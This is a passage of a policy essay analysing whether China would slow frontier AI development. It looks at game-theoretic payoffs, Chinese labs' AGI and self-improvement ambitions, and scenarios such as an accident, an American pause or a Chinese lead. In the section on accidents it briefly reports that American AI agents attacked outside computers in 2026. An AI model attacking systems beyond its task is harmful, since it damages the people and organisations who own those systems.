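A country with less computing power might gain from a joint slowdown, since it would stop falling further behind. In May 2026 Liang told investors that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and that China was 12 to 18 months behind America. But if an agreement froze America's lead, as Amodei's proposed chip controls might, the 3 in the table could drop to 2. China would then slow only if *d* was above 2, and in that case it would slow even without America's offer.

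Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma is real but that he doubts superintelligence would give its first owner a "decisive strategic advantage". If China's leaders share that doubt, they would expect to lose less by slowing alone. If the 0 in the table rises to 1, the harm they would need to expect before slowing alone falls from 2 to 1.

### Are Chinese laboratories pursuing general AI?

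How much China's leaders hope for and fear from AI depends on how powerful they expect it to become. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economic research centre in Washington, told Thompson that Chinese companies are more serious about AGI than most people believe. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both name it as their goal. Others talk to investors about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Chorzempa says the companies see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American solutions to safety problems.

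The record of Liang's meeting with investors, which leaked in July 2026, supports Chorzempa's view. DeepSeek did not confirm that it was authentic, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026). But *What Did Liang Wenfeng Discuss in 3 Hours 44 Minutes?* (Li and Wen, 2026) reports that an institution that had invested in the company vouched for it. In the record, Liang says that DeepSeek works only on the main route to AGI and treats its products as by-products. According to Phoenix Technology's *Liang Wenfeng's Fundraising Meeting* (2026), that route passes through AI agents to models that keep learning after training. Liang expects such a model to develop its own successor. Founders often exaggerate to raise money, but Liang also warned investors not to expect quick profits.

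Other Chinese developers do similar work without calling it "recursive self-improvement". In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian reports that a system at the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026, the company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code.

Sheehan, by contrast, says that Xi sees AI as a tool that can improve a huge number of industries, and that China's leaders don't treat each advance as a step towards AGI. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told AFP that Beijing considers AI "something closer to electricity or the automobile". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that the government has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need.

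Sources disagree about how the AI+ plan relates to AGI. Transformer says the plan never mentions AGI, while Johnson links its targets to AGI and argues that Beijing treats wide adoption and frontier research as parts of the same effort. Johnson also cites local AGI programmes that began in 2020. These programmes show official interest, but local governments also start programmes to please their superiors.

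In a comparison that is out of date, Transformer noted that Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, had raised about $2bn in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13bn in OpenAI. DeepSeek has since raised more than three times Zhipu's total in one round, but that is only about 6 percent of the $122bn OpenAI raised in a single round in 2026.

Some of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and businesses use the English abbreviation loosely. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that jokes about being "all about bubbles". But the five-year plan of March 2026 lists exploring paths to AGI separately from general-purpose models, so its drafters apparently meant something more ambitious. Many Chinese scientists think reaching AGI will involve robots that learn from the physical world. That approach would probably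 take longer than automating software research, and it suits a country with many factories and too few chips.

Qian's description of Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" fits the evidence best. Some laboratories are seriously pursuing AGI, but the state supports them mainly because it wants better industry. Leaders who see AI as an industrial tool would give up relatively little by stopping frontier development, but they also have little reason to fear it. If they came to believe that AGI was near, both the risks and the potential gains would seem greater to them. Foreigners who try to frighten Beijing into slowing down could therefore lead it to speed up.

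### If a serious AI accident happened in China

If a Chinese AI agent shut down a hospital network or a payment system and the public saw it happen, officials would probably act within a month. They might freeze the registration of similar products and tighten the rules for agents, while most existing services kept running. This prediction is fairly safe because China's past pauses usually followed something the public could see and mainly restricted growth.

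It is much less certain that China's leaders would stop training. They could blame the accident on one company's carelessness, as they blamed the Wenzhou crash on faulty signals and poor management. They would stop training only if they believed the next model would be more dangerous however carefully companies used it. Evidence of catastrophic risk in Chinese models might convince them, as Singer suggests, but not if it stayed inside a laboratory.

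An accident abroad would probably have less effect. China froze reactor approvals after Fukushima, but there was no known Chinese freeze on AI after American AI agents attacked outside computers in 2026. Tse says recent incidents have made AI a higher priority for Beijing, but so far officials have responded mainly with guidance and warnings.

### If America slowed down

Beijing has no record of stopping a prized industry because a rival had stopped its own. China kept building reactors as Germany retreated from nuclear power, although Germany was hardly a rival in that field. If the United States halted frontier AI, China would probably keep developing it at first and use the time to catch up. Liang told investors that he wanted to cut America's lead to six months and then to three.

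Voluntary promises by American companies would be especially unlikely to change this. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sam Altman scaled back OpenAI's AI development in September 2026. Yet at the Hong Kong forum in December, Gao Wen rejected restrictions on development. Beijing has no way to check whether OpenAI has slowed down, and a company can reverse such a decision.

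An American slowdown might still slow China somewhat. If Chorzempa is right that Chinese laboratories are fast followers, they would have fewer new American methods to copy and would have to solve more problems themselves.

A binding American slowdown that Chinese inspectors could verify would be a much better test of Beijing's intentions, particularly if it came without new chip controls. Washington has not offered one, and before the September summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that China worries about others using "security" to hold back its technology, so Beijing would be suspicious of any offer. One can be fairly confident that China would not stop in the first months, but there is little basis for predicting what it would do after a year of verified American restraint.

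### If China took the lead

If Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong, as Singer and Sheehan argue, a Chinese lead in AI could make restraint more likely. But their protectiveness towards DeepSeek and the export controls they proposed in 2026 suggest they would mainly try to keep the technology in China. If a Chinese company built the world's best model, they would probably restrict who could use it and stop the company from publishing its weights. They would have much less reason to stop the kind of training that produced it.

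A lead in frontier AI would still make a pause easier, because China could stop for a few months without falling behind, as it could with nuclear power in 2011. Chinese laboratories would also encounter new dangers first and have no American solutions to borrow. But a pause would mean giving up an advantage that China's leaders have sought since at least 2017 and that the armed forces would want to keep.

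Beijing is therefore more likely to tighten its control over the leading company than to order a pause, but there is little evidence for either. The 2021 crackdown mostly spared the advanced technologies that Beijing wanted, and China has never led the world in a technology that its leaders thought might escape human control.
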